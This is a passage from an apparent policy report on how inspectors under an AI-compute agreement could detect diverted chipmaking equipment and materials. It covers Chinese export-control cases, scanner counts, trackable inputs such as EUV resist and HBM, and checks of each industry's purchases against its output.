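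Diversion is even harder to detect from purchases at memory sites because they are so large. The OECD lists several new memory fabs with planned capacities of 150,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. If a DRAM site with 100,000 wafer starts a month diverted a tenth of them to a 7 nm line, its immersion exposures would rise by only about 9 percent. To detect that, an inspector would have to forecast the site's resist purchases to within about 3 percent. However, most memory fabs make only memory, and a site that switched to logic would need different machines for the transistors and wiring.

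Inspectors have the advantage of already knowing where a mixed site is. If an agreement let them inside, they could compare the machines with the site's declared processes and examine partly finished wafers.

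## Tools bought for mature chips and used for advanced ones

Since 2022, the United States and its allies have tried to sell China's chipmakers tools for mature chips without equipping them to make AI chips. An inspector under an AI agreement would face much the same problem, so China's experience is the best real-world evidence of how well mature production can hide advanced production.

### How stated plans decide what a fab can buy

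Governments control chipmaking tools by machine, by buyer and by use, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* explains. A supplier needs a US license to send certain machines, such as the most advanced etchers, to any buyer in China, or to send any American equipment to a company on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organizations. It also needs a license if the buyer seems likely to use an otherwise unrestricted machine to make advanced chips.

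Many machines work for both mature and advanced chips, so an official cannot tell from the machine alone which kind it will make. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese companies not on a restricted list could buy such machines without a license. A company can therefore import machines for a declared 28 nm line that it could not import for a declared 7 nm line.

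Suppliers could still get licenses to sell to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, after it went on the Entity List in December 2020. US officials applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and judged other applications case by case. From 2021 through 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, of which officials approved 110 and denied 22. The committee thinks the approved exports were very likely not advanced equipment, but a machine that both 28 nm and 7 nm lines need does not count as "uniquely required" for 7 nm chips.

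### One scanner for two kinds of chip

An immersion scanner (a DUV immersion lithography machine) can print the finest wires on a 28 nm chip in one exposure. With multi-patterning, it can also print the finest wires on a 7 nm chip. Ball (2025), of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, told a House subcommittee that this made immersion scanners perhaps the best example of a tool that serves both mature and advanced chips.

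Each extra exposure has to land within a few nanometers of the right place, or some wires will end up too close together. Engineers call this accuracy overlay. ASML's newer scanners have better overlay, so an older model will probably ruin more chips, but it can still make advanced ones.

In late 2023, the Netherlands restricted three of ASML's better lithography machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, for all of China. Most Chinese buyers could still get the older NXT:1980i, although the House Select Committee on the CCP says it can also make 7 nm chips. In 2024, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the 1980i nearly tripled, "purportedly" for mature fabs.

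### How many scanners the reference fab needs

ASML shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024, including 129 immersion scanners, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. The House committee puts China's share of ASML's immersion scanners at 26 percent in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Seventy percent of 129 is about 90 machines, which is also Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony by a former White House and State Department official, says China bought only 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The committee's shares cover all sales to China, so they may include sales to foreign-owned plants there.

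Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one scanner could make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year if it ran nonstop at 275 wafers an hour. No fab achieves this, because scanners need maintenance and adjustment and sometimes wait for wafers.

The reference fab would need about 4.2 million immersion exposures a year (35 for each of its 120,000 wafers). The table shows how many scanners that takes at different shares of the theoretical maximum, rounded up to whole machines.

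| Share of maximum achieved | Exposures per scanner per year | Scanners for the reference fab | Reference fabs that 90 scanners could equip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 million | 2 | 45 |
| 70% | 1.7 million | 3 | 30 |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 4 | 22 |
| 30% | 0.7 million | 6 | 15 |

Half the maximum is a reasonable assumption, so the fab would need about four scanners, or 4 percent of what China bought in 2024. A builder might want one or two spares, since losing one of four would cut output by a quarter. Even if the fab used immersion scanners for all of its roughly 105 exposures per wafer, which would be wasteful, it would need only 11.

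Four immersion scanners would look normal at a mature fab. A 28 nm fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month needs about 3.8 million immersion exposures a year, so it would also lawfully own four.

The national total did look odd, because China's purchases rose about fivefold in two years. If scanners achieved 50 percent of their maximum output, all the planned and unfinished Chinese mature-logic fabs counted by the OECD would need at most 29. Two large DRAM sites, each starting 100,000 wafers a month, would need another 36, which leaves about 25 of the 90 machines unexplained. But if scanners achieved only 30 percent, the logic fabs and DRAM sites together would need more than 100. Chinese buyers also had good reason to stock up before the rules tightened further. An inspector in 2024 would have been right to ask questions, but could not have concluded from the total that anyone was diverting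 scanners.

China's output of AI chips also does not show whether the scanners are being used as their buyers declared. The House committee reports a US government assessment that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 AI chips in China in 2025. If each contained two dies the size of an H100's and the yield was 20 percent, those chips would have taken about 32,000 wafers, or roughly one scanner's work for a year. Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 would take about four scanners. SMIC also makes phone processors at 7 nm, so it needs more scanners than these figures suggest. Still, China could meet Huawei's target even if more than 80 of the 90 scanners were used exactly as declared.

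### SMIC's bridge and Huawei's neighbors

The best-known case of suspected sharing involves two SMIC fabs. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track, connects them. One fab is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic. The other is declared to run only mature processes, so it could import tools that the first could not.

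If a bridge connected the advanced fab to the mature one, a partly finished 7 nm wafer could cross to the mature fab for an exposure or an etch, then return. Every tool would stay in the building its buyer had declared, so customs records, serial numbers and even location trackers would look correct.

Patel and colleagues also describe a network of fabs linked to Huawei. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. One of its unlisted companies, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. Pengjin's stated business was gallium nitride chips, which are mostly for power and radio devices. Another unlisted company, Pensun, had a new fab next to SMIC.

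The House committee links three companies, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, to Huawei's network. All three were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five largest toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The United States did not restrict them until December 2024. A Shenzhen government investment company owns SwaySure, PST and PXW.

Sales by the American toolmaker Lam Research show how purchases can shift from restricted companies to ones not yet restricted. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that newer companies were taking over the work of the restricted ones.

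The table separates what investigators documented from what they concluded.

| Case | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's joined fabs | A track connects a restricted fab to an unrestricted one | The unrestricted fab's tools help make advanced chips |
| Pengjin and PXW | An unlisted company was building across the street from a listed one | The two share equipment |
| SMIC's newer sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin | Public descriptions say 28 nm, and the sites are unlisted | They are working on processes well below 28 nm |
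| NXT:1980i scanners | Chinese orders nearly tripled in a year | Some of the machines went to advanced lines |

The inferences are plausible, but none of these sources traces a particular machine declared for mature chips to the production of advanced ones. Patel and colleagues fairly ask whether readers believe nothing crosses the bridge, but the question is not evidence of what crosses it. McGuire says evidence suggests SMIC's newer sites are going below 28 nm, but doesn't describe that evidence. Ball says buyers either stockpile NXT:1980i scanners or divert them to advanced lines. An inspector would need to know which they are doing.

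SMIC certainly uses immersion scanners to make advanced chips, because it sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without having any EUV machines, but that does not show how it got the scanners. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that restricted companies can still use equipment they bought before the controls. Fedasiuk and Torres mention a scanner designed for 28 nm that SMIC was testing for 7 nm, but the article they cite is about a Chinese-made machine. This example shows that the same scanner can be used for mature and advanced chips, but it is not evidence of false declarations to foreign suppliers.

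The companies have said little about individual sites. All five toolmakers told the House committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Patel and colleagues' article includes no reply from SMIC or Huawei.

### The Applied Materials case

The best-documented enforcement case over tools for SMIC depended on where the tools came from. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, the American toolmaker Applied Materials committed 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022 (*Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, 2026). The equipment, worth about $126 million, was for ion implanters, the machines that shoot dopants into silicon. Applied shipped equipment for 54 implanters to SMIC and its subsidiaries without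 the required licenses, and tried to ship equipment for two more.

Applied partly built the equipment in Massachusetts, finished it in South Korea and sent it on to China. It reasoned that enough work in South Korea would free the equipment from American rules. Customs officials use a similar test, called substantial transformation, to decide which country a product comes from. The law firm Fenwick explains that the bureau rejected this test because it is not part of the export rules.

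Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security has ever imposed, according to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). In a statement reported by Supply Chain Dive, the company said settling was in the best interest of its customers, employees and shareholders, and that it remained committed to complying with trade rules.

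The charges concern unlicensed shipments to a named buyer, not a false declaration of a tool's use. But the case shows that enforcement can be slow even when the seller keeps good records. More than three and a half years passed between the last attempted shipment and the penalty. In that time, the reference fab could have made about 5 million processors at a 20 percent yield.

### Rules based on what a tool can do

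Officials could control machines based on what they can do, which would avoid guessing a buyer's intentions. Fedasiuk and Torres propose setting thresholds for measurable properties of a scanner, including its wavelength, aperture and overlay. The House committee and McGuire would go further and restrict sales to China of every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, because all advanced fabs use that size.

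These rules would be much harder to evade with a false declaration, but they would also affect honest buyers. A threshold strict enough to cover the NXT:1980i would cover the scanner that ordinary 28 nm fabs want. The 300 mm rule would cover most fabs making chips at 90 nm and below. McGuire sees that as an advantage because he also wants to slow China's growth in mature chips.

An AI agreement could use the same thresholds without banning any sales. Any scanner able to make 7 nm chips would go on a register and be checked by inspectors, whatever its owner planned to do with it. The House committee recommends similar controls for tools that China may still buy: sales only to final users, notice of each export, location tracking, and routine inspections by the toolmakers.

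Of these, only inspections would help much with a wafer bridge. Patel and colleagues want officials to repeat their checks, because a fab can change what it makes after the first visit. But American inspections in China require permission from the Chinese authorities, as IAPS points out. Data from the machines might help too. Patel and colleagues say advanced tools send detailed information to the manufacturer's support staff, though Chinese law limits what American companies can share abroad. A scanner's records could show a switch from 28 nm to 7 nm chips, because a 7 nm wafer needs about four times as many immersion exposures.

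### The MATCH Act and its critics

A bill in Congress would replace much of the current system with a ban covering all of China. Members introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and list five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also cover support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the United States would claim authority over all allied chipmaking tools built with American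 technology, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by a group that supports the bill.

As of December 5, lawmakers were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the yearly defense act before the holiday recess, according to *US Congress Pushes MATCH Act to Widen Chip Equipment Ban* (Yeh, 2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Dutch government says it should make its own decisions about exports, and the EU's trade commissioner has also objected.

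China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and Yeh reports a JPMorgan estimate that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

ASML also argues that the bill would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking, according to Kuaikeji's *US Plans Tighter Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2026). CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and will continue either way. According to the House committee, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. That rise is consistent with either view, because during those years China was trying to replace foreign tools and the United States was tightening its controls.

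American toolmakers have also complained that rules binding only them send business to foreign rivals. In a 2024 letter, two members of Congress from California warned that some companies were at risk of a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues call this absurd, because the two years after the first broad controls were among the best ever for these companies. But they also say that China was the main reason for the higher profit margins, as its chipmakers bought heavily before gaps in the controls closed. Those years are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the gaps did close. ASML's former chief executive gave better support for their view. He said that if China could not build the fabs, someone else would, and ASML's prospects for 2030 would not change much.

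### Known fabs with unknown uses

All the fabs in these disputes had known addresses. Analysts could find them in satellite images, and several appeared in the toolmakers' customer records. The open question was what the fabs were making, so the Chinese evidence is about misdeclared use and is little help in judging whether a state could hide an entire site.

To equip a hidden site, a state would have to move scanners from their declared locations or never declare them. If ASML's records showed 90 deliveries and inspectors found only 86 machines, forecast error could not explain the difference.

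The scanners would also need regular maintenance. CNAS cites an industry expert who says ASML needs to service its machines about every six months, and argues that losing this service would significantly degrade China's scanners within a year. A hidden fab would therefore have to bring ASML's engineers to its undeclared site or learn to maintain the machines without them.

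## Inputs that few industries besides advanced chipmaking use

Scanners are easy to track because one company makes most of them and keeps servicing them. Few other inputs are as easy to track, so an inspector with limited staff would have to choose among them.

### Four tests

An input is worth tracking if the answer to most of these questions is yes:

- Do few industries outside advanced chipmaking buy it?
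- Would a fab struggle to work without it?
- Do only a few companies make it?
- Are a fab's purchases large or regular enough to notice?

An unusual buyer of an input is easy to spot when few others use it. If a fab can switch to a substitute, it may not buy the input at all. Inspectors have fewer sets of records to check if the input has few suppliers, and more than one chance to detect the purchases if the fab has to buy it regularly.

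An inspector can also be wrong about who else uses an input. In 2001, Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought the specification was too tight for an ordinary weapon and concluded that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department disagreed, because the tubes matched the bodies of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets and that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specification partly to make the rockets more accurate. An order for an unusually pure gas or finely made part could also have an ordinary explanation that an inspector has not thought of.

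### Ranking the inputs

The table scores each input on the four tests, with 2 for a pass, 1 for a partial pass and 0 for a fail.

| Input | Few other users | Hard to do without | Few suppliers | Noticeable purchases | Total | Main lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners and parts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Phone and computer processors, DRAM |
| HBM | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Declared AI chips, some supercomputer and network chips |
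| EUV photoresist | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Phone and computer processors, DRAM |
| Substrates for large packages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Server processors, network chips |
| EUV mask blanks | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Phone and computer processors, DRAM |
| EUV pellicles | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Mostly phone and computer processors |
| Multi-beam mask writers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Mask makers for all advanced chips |
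| Immersion photoresist | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 28 nm chips, DRAM, flash |
| Precursors and epitaxy for the newest transistors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Phone and computer processors |
| Molybdenum and other new metals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Flash |

These scores are rough judgments, and changing one by a single point would reorder the middle of the table. The totals also wrongly imply that a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. If a fab can do without an input, an inspector may find no purchases of it, even if only a few companies sell it.

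### EUV scanners and their parts

ASML's *Financial performance*, from its 2025 annual report, records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. Each machine costs around $250 million, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). heise's *Lithography systems* names TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among ASML's customers. Delivery of an EUV machine to a company that had never owned one would need an explanation.

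The reference fab would need only a few EUV scanners. With 12 EUV layers, it would make 1.44 million EUV exposures a year. A current scanner can expose about 220 wafers an hour, or 0.96 million a year at half its theoretical maximum, so two would be enough. A newer process with 25 EUV layers would need four. Two to four scanners are 4 to 8 percent of the EUV scanners ASML sold in 2025, but the percentage matters little because an inspector can count every scanner.

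An EUV scanner shows that its owner makes advanced chips, but not necessarily AI chips. Suppose a phone company sells 200 million phones a year, each with a 100 mm² processor. At the defect density that gives a 60 percent yield on H100-sized dies, a wafer would provide about 600 good phone processors. The company would need about 333,000 wafers a year, almost three times as many as the reference fab processes.

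DRAM makers also use EUV. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that ASML expects a new, denser DRAM cell design to require more EUV and immersion layers. Flash makers have much less use for EUV because they add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of cells.

ASML is also preparing to make more machines. It had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Inspectors will have more machines to count, but each will still have a serial number and a known first owner.

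Parts are harder to track because an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). No inspector could track them all, but only a few parts are both essential and hard to copy. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) singles out light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, and recommends that the United States and Germany control their export. The mirrors are probably the most useful to track because they have few uses outside EUV and take months to make.

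### EUV masks, pellicles and resist

An EUV mask starts as a blank, a glass plate coated with about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers that reflect EUV light. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all blanks. Blanks do well on three of the tests but badly on purchase size, because a fab needs only one mask per layer for each chip design, however many wafers it prints. If the reference fab made one AI chip design and used 50 blanks a year, including spares and replacements, the blanks would weigh about 16 kg in total.

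A finished mask carries the pattern of one layer of one particular chip, so an inspector could learn more from it than from any other input. But the largest chipmakers make many of their own masks, and those masks never appear in sales records. Khan recommends controlling both masks and the machines that make them.

The newest of those machines, multi-beam mask writers, draw the pattern with hundreds of thousands of electron beams at once. IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan dominate the market. A multi-beam machine can write a complicated mask in about half a day, while an older single-beam machine may take days. That delay matters much more to a company with many customers than to a fab making one product. At three days per mask, a single-beam machine would finish 25 EUV masks in 75 days. A multi-beam writer is a good sign of advanced mask making, but its absence does not rule out a hidden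 fab.

A pellicle is a very thin film stretched over a mask to keep dust off the pattern. If each one lasted 10,000 wafers, the reference fab would need 144 a year for a dozen EUV masks. A fab can work without pellicles by inspecting its masks more often, so pellicles score zero on how hard they are to do without.

AI chips give a fab more reason to use pellicles. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so a mask for an H100-sized die usually carries a single copy of the chip. A speck of dust in the wrong place on that mask would ruin every die on every wafer until someone noticed. A mask for a 100 mm² phone processor can carry about eight copies, so the same speck would ruin one die in eight.

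EUV photoresist is a better sign because a fab has to keep buying it. Fabs use it up as printers use up ink, in Khan's comparison, and it usually expires within about a year, which limits stockpiling. At 2 milliliters per exposure, the reference fab would use about 2,900 liters a year, or 8 liters a day.

Even in this specialized market, that amount could go unnoticed in total sales. The 92 EUV machines ASML sold in 2024 and 2025 could make about 89 million exposures a year at half their maximum speed. The fab's share would be at most 1.6 percent, or 3.4 percent with 25 EUV layers. Both are below 5.9 percent, the smallest diversion that could be detected with a 2 percent forecast error. The list of customers would be more useful than the total, because nobody without an EUV scanner needs a steady supply of EUV resist.

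Khan argues that resists are easy to control because each kind is specific to a process. This argument holds for EUV resist but not for immersion resist, which mature and memory fabs also buy. Immersion resist still belongs on the list because advanced fabs need it whether or not they use EUV.

### New transistors and new metals

In most advanced chips made before 2025, the transistors are built on upright silicon fins. The newest designs replace each fin with a stack of thin silicon sheets and wrap the gate, the part that switches the current, around each sheet. To make the stack, a fab grows alternating crystal layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, a process called epitaxy, then etches away the silicon-germanium.

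Making nanosheet transistors requires gases such as germane and disilane, along with precursors for the very thin films around the sheets. Makers of 2 nm phone and computer processors buy the same materials. Epitaxy machines also have many older uses, including growing the top layer on some wafers and parts of 28 nm transistors. More importantly, a fab can make AI chips without nanosheets, as the H100 uses older fin-shaped transistors.

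Molybdenum is an even weaker sign. Chipmakers are adopting it because it can conduct better than tungsten in very narrow wires, but flash makers were early customers. Semiconductor Digest reported around 2022 that memory makers were studying molybdenum as a replacement for tungsten and could start volume production by 2025. At that time, the consultancy TECHCET had not found a molybdenum precursor on the market. Based on the earlier estimate for tungsten, flash makers would use about six times as much molybdenum per wafer as a logic fab if they replaced all their tungsten with it. Ruthenium, another candidate for very narrow wires, is also used in hard disks. A 7 nm fab can do without either metal by using tungsten, copper and cobalt.

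*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names four materials to put on an international register. Only specialty photoresist does well on these tests, and only if it is EUV resist. Demand from flash memory production could hide diverted tungsten hexafluoride, and disilane and the chamber parts have many other buyers in ordinary chipmaking.

### HBM and large packages

None of the inputs discussed so far would show whether a factory is making AI chips or graphics cards. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) point out in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* that the two take the same equipment and materials to make. The clearest difference is the memory. A consumer graphics card normally has separate memory chips soldered around the processor, while an H100 has five or six HBM stacks inside the processor's package.

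The reference fab would use 7.5 to 23 million HBM stacks a year, at five for each of its 1.5 to 4.6 million processors. The world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips would contain about 100 million stacks if they averaged five each. The fab's yearly needs would be 7 to 23 percent of that number, a much larger share than for most gases and acids, so its purchases would probably be visible even in the world total.

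Koopmanschap and Barten name only three companies that make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These suppliers' biggest customers make lawful AI chips, so the most plausible source of diverted HBM is a declared AI chipmaker that orders more than it needs. Some supercomputer and network processors also use HBM.

HBM is an imperfect sign for two reasons. First, some AI chips use ordinary graphics memory or memory built into the processor instead, though this usually makes it harder to train large models. Second, a small violation needs far fewer stacks. Ten thousand processors would use 50,000 stacks, which weigh only about 10 kg in total. That would barely show up in customs data on weight, so an inspector would have to rely on the memory makers' sales records.

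HBM is also much easier to track as finished stacks than as wafers, because the wafers would take up less than 2 percent of the world's DRAM capacity. If a state made its own stacks in a declared DRAM plant, an inspector would have to look for the later steps, such as stacking the dies.

The package is the other strong sign. An AI processor and its HBM usually sit on a silicon interposer. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. Koopmanschap and Barten say that TSMC dominates this kind of packaging, with no alternative at comparable scale or yield. MEMS makers use some of the same machines, but few other products combine a large processor, several HBM stacks and an interposer.

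Substrates alone are less distinctive, because server processors and network chips also need large ones, though phone processors need only small ones. Most makers of high-end substrates also use the same insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. The reference fab would need 1.5 to 4.6 million large substrates a year. A large order from a company that sells neither servers nor network equipment would be worth investigating. The firm that assembles the package has the best information, because it handles both the processor and the memory.

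### What remains without EUV

A fab that uses only DUV lithography doesn't need EUV inputs (scanners, mask blanks, pellicles and resist). It can also make its masks on single-beam writers, build FinFET transistors and use older metals. A fab that makes these choices doesn't need most of the inputs in the table, including one of the two tied for first place.

Chinese companies already make advanced chips this way because they have no other choice. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relies on DUV while its researchers work on EUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Yu said Huawei was compensating with chip designs that shorten the wiring and with faster links between processors. SMIC makes all its AI chips without EUV, so an inspector looking only for EUV purchases would miss them.

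HBM and large packages remain useful signs, since an AI processor needs them whichever lithography method the fab uses. The fab itself differs from a mature line mainly in how much of certain ordinary materials it uses per wafer.

Immersion resist shows this difference best, but an inspector must know what a site is supposed to make to tell whether its resist use is suspicious. If the 28 nm site in the earlier example converted a quarter of its production to 7 nm, it would average just under 15 immersion exposures per wafer. That is nearly twice the usual number for 28 nm but fewer than the roughly 18 that a DRAM wafer needs.

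Multi-patterning also takes more deposition and etching. The method that replaces each coarse line with two thin walls, called spacers, needs an extra film each time it is used. Suppose a 7 nm wafer needs 12 of these films. A 28 nm wafer needs none for patterning, but it needs perhaps three similar films to form walls beside each transistor's gate. The 7 nm wafer needs those three too, so it uses 15 in total, five times as many as the 28 nm wafer.

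Even five times as many films would use little material. Twelve oxide films, each 20 nm thick, contain about 37 milligrams of oxide per wafer, so the reference fab would deposit 4.5 kg a year. If 99 percent of a typical precursor were wasted, the fab would still need only about 1.3 tons a year. DRAM and flash makers buy the same precursors, partly for their own multi-patterning.

Each round of this method also adds about three etches, so the fab would need more etching gas and etching machines per wafer. Mature fabs already buy the same kinds of gas and machines, so none of these purchases would prove a violation on its own, as a delivery of EUV resist to an undeclared fab would.

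### When the state makes its own inputs

An input is easiest to track when it crosses a border or its maker is under another government's authority. If a state produces the input domestically, there is no trade record, and the state can control the companies that hold the sales records.

China's domestic production might extend to EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. Former ASML engineers worked there under false names, and the machine filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could generate EUV light by early 2025 but had not yet produced working chips. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

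In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its parts came from China. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) says the Chinese source is still three to five years from mass production. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), one expert says such announcements may be aimed at getting export controls lifted, and another points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

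Forecasts of Chinese lithography seem to disagree widely, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Source | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government goal, reported by Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, reported by Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale production with Chinese immersion scanners at 7 nm | Mid-2030s |
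| Low and colleagues | Large-scale production with Chinese EUV scanners | Late 2030s |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | A viable Chinese EUV machine | Not within the next decade |

Reuters' dates and Low and colleagues' dates could all be right. ASML had early EUV machines by 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. A similar gap after a first working chip in 2030 would put large-scale production in the early 2040s, though Chinese engineers could shorten that gap by learning from ASML's example.

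An inspector has to worry long before large-scale commercial production begins, because a state breaking an agreement could use a machine that is too slow to sell. Low and colleagues argue that large-scale commercial production is the milestone that matters, which makes sense for forecasting competition between the United States and China.

An earlier ASML scanner handled about 125 wafers an hour with a source of roughly 250 watts. If speed were proportional to power, a scanner with a 15-watt source could handle 7.5 wafers an hour, and the reference fab would need about 44 of them running half the time. But 5,000 H100-sized chips take only about 130 wafers at 60 percent yield. Those wafers need 1,560 EUV exposures, which one such scanner could make in nine days running nonstop. Even at 5 percent yield, the scanner would need only about 15 weeks. Langdao Silex has built only the light source,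 though, and the mirrors and the rest of the scanner may be harder to build.

Domestic immersion scanners are closer to regular use and would help the DUV-only route. Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five in 2026, and fabs began testing them at 28 nm, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reports a plan to make about 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT among the first customers. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares that with ASML's roughly 130 a year.

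Twenty machines would still be a lot for one hidden fab. The reference fab needs about four ASML immersion scanners. In 2021, Khan expected a Chinese immersion scanner then in development to be less than a third as fast as the leading models. If the new machines run at a third of ASML's speed, the fab would need 12 of them, eight fewer than one year's production. They would also have to align multi-patterned layers accurately enough for 7 nm, and a successful test at 28 nm would not show that they can.

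An agreement could require Chinese toolmakers to declare every scanner they make and let inspectors count them. A scanner factory is large and needs specialized suppliers, so it would be hard to overlook. But the inspectors would depend on China, the state they suspected, for access and records, whereas ASML can give them its delivery records from the Netherlands.

Some domestic machines still depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, helped develop an advanced DUV scanner that SMIC is testing. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Financial Times found the scanner uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Optics were also the main weakness of the Shenzhen prototype, so lenses and mirrors may remain useful to track after a state can build the rest of the machine.

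Second-hand sales make those parts harder to trace. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen project had salvaged parts from older ASML machines and sometimes bought through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and auctions in China were selling older ASML machines as recently as October 2025. An inspector would need to know where old scanners went and whether they were still complete. Reuters learned what the prototype's parts were for from people who knew about the project.

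## Checking each industry's purchases against its output

Forecasting a plant's purchases requires guessing how busy the plant will be. An inspector who waits until the end of the year can instead count what the plant made. Display plants ship panels, solar factories ship cells, and chip fabs ship wafers or the chips cut from them.

### From output to expected use

A plant's purchases should roughly equal what its production required, plus whatever it stored or sold on. Anything left over is unexplained:

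unexplained amount = purchases − (output × use per unit) − increase in stock − resales

Use per unit is the amount of material used per square meter of panel or solar cell, or per wafer. If a plant diverts nothing, its unexplained amount should be close to zero, but errors in the other terms will push it up or down. The earlier detection formula still applies, with the error in expected use replacing the forecast error.

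If the errors in output and in use per unit are unrelated, they combine like this:

combined error = √(output error² + use-per-unit error²)

Suppose an inspector can count panels to within 1 percent but knows the gas used per panel only to within 20 percent. The combined error in estimated gas use is 20.02 percent, so counting the panels more carefully would barely reduce it. For wafers, however, nearly all the error comes from the count, because every wafer start uses exactly one wafer.

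The table applies this to four industries. Both errors in each row are assumptions, the first about how well an outsider could do with public figures and the second about how well an inspector could do with the plants' own records.

| Industry and input | Lawful use per year | Assumed error | Diversion it could hide, in reference fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells in China, hydrofluoric acid | 105,000 t | 30%, then 3% | 1,000, then 100 |
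| Displays worldwide, NF₃ | 13,800 t | 20%, then 3% | 67, then 10 |
| Mature chips and memory worldwide, 300 mm wafers | 101 million | 5%, then 1% | 123, then 25 |
| MEMS worldwide, wafer area | 130 MSI | 5%, then 1% | 1.5, then 0.3 |

Good records reduce the amount of diversion that each industry's ordinary demand could hide by a factor of five to ten. In every industry except MEMS, that is still enough to hide ten or more fabs, so the inspector has to do the calculation for each plant separately.

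Public data are rarely enough to check an industry's purchases against its output, because fab databases list capacity rather than output, and display makers differ in what they disclose about their gases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2019) found that some large LCD panel suppliers reported their fluorinated gas emissions only privately or directly to customers.

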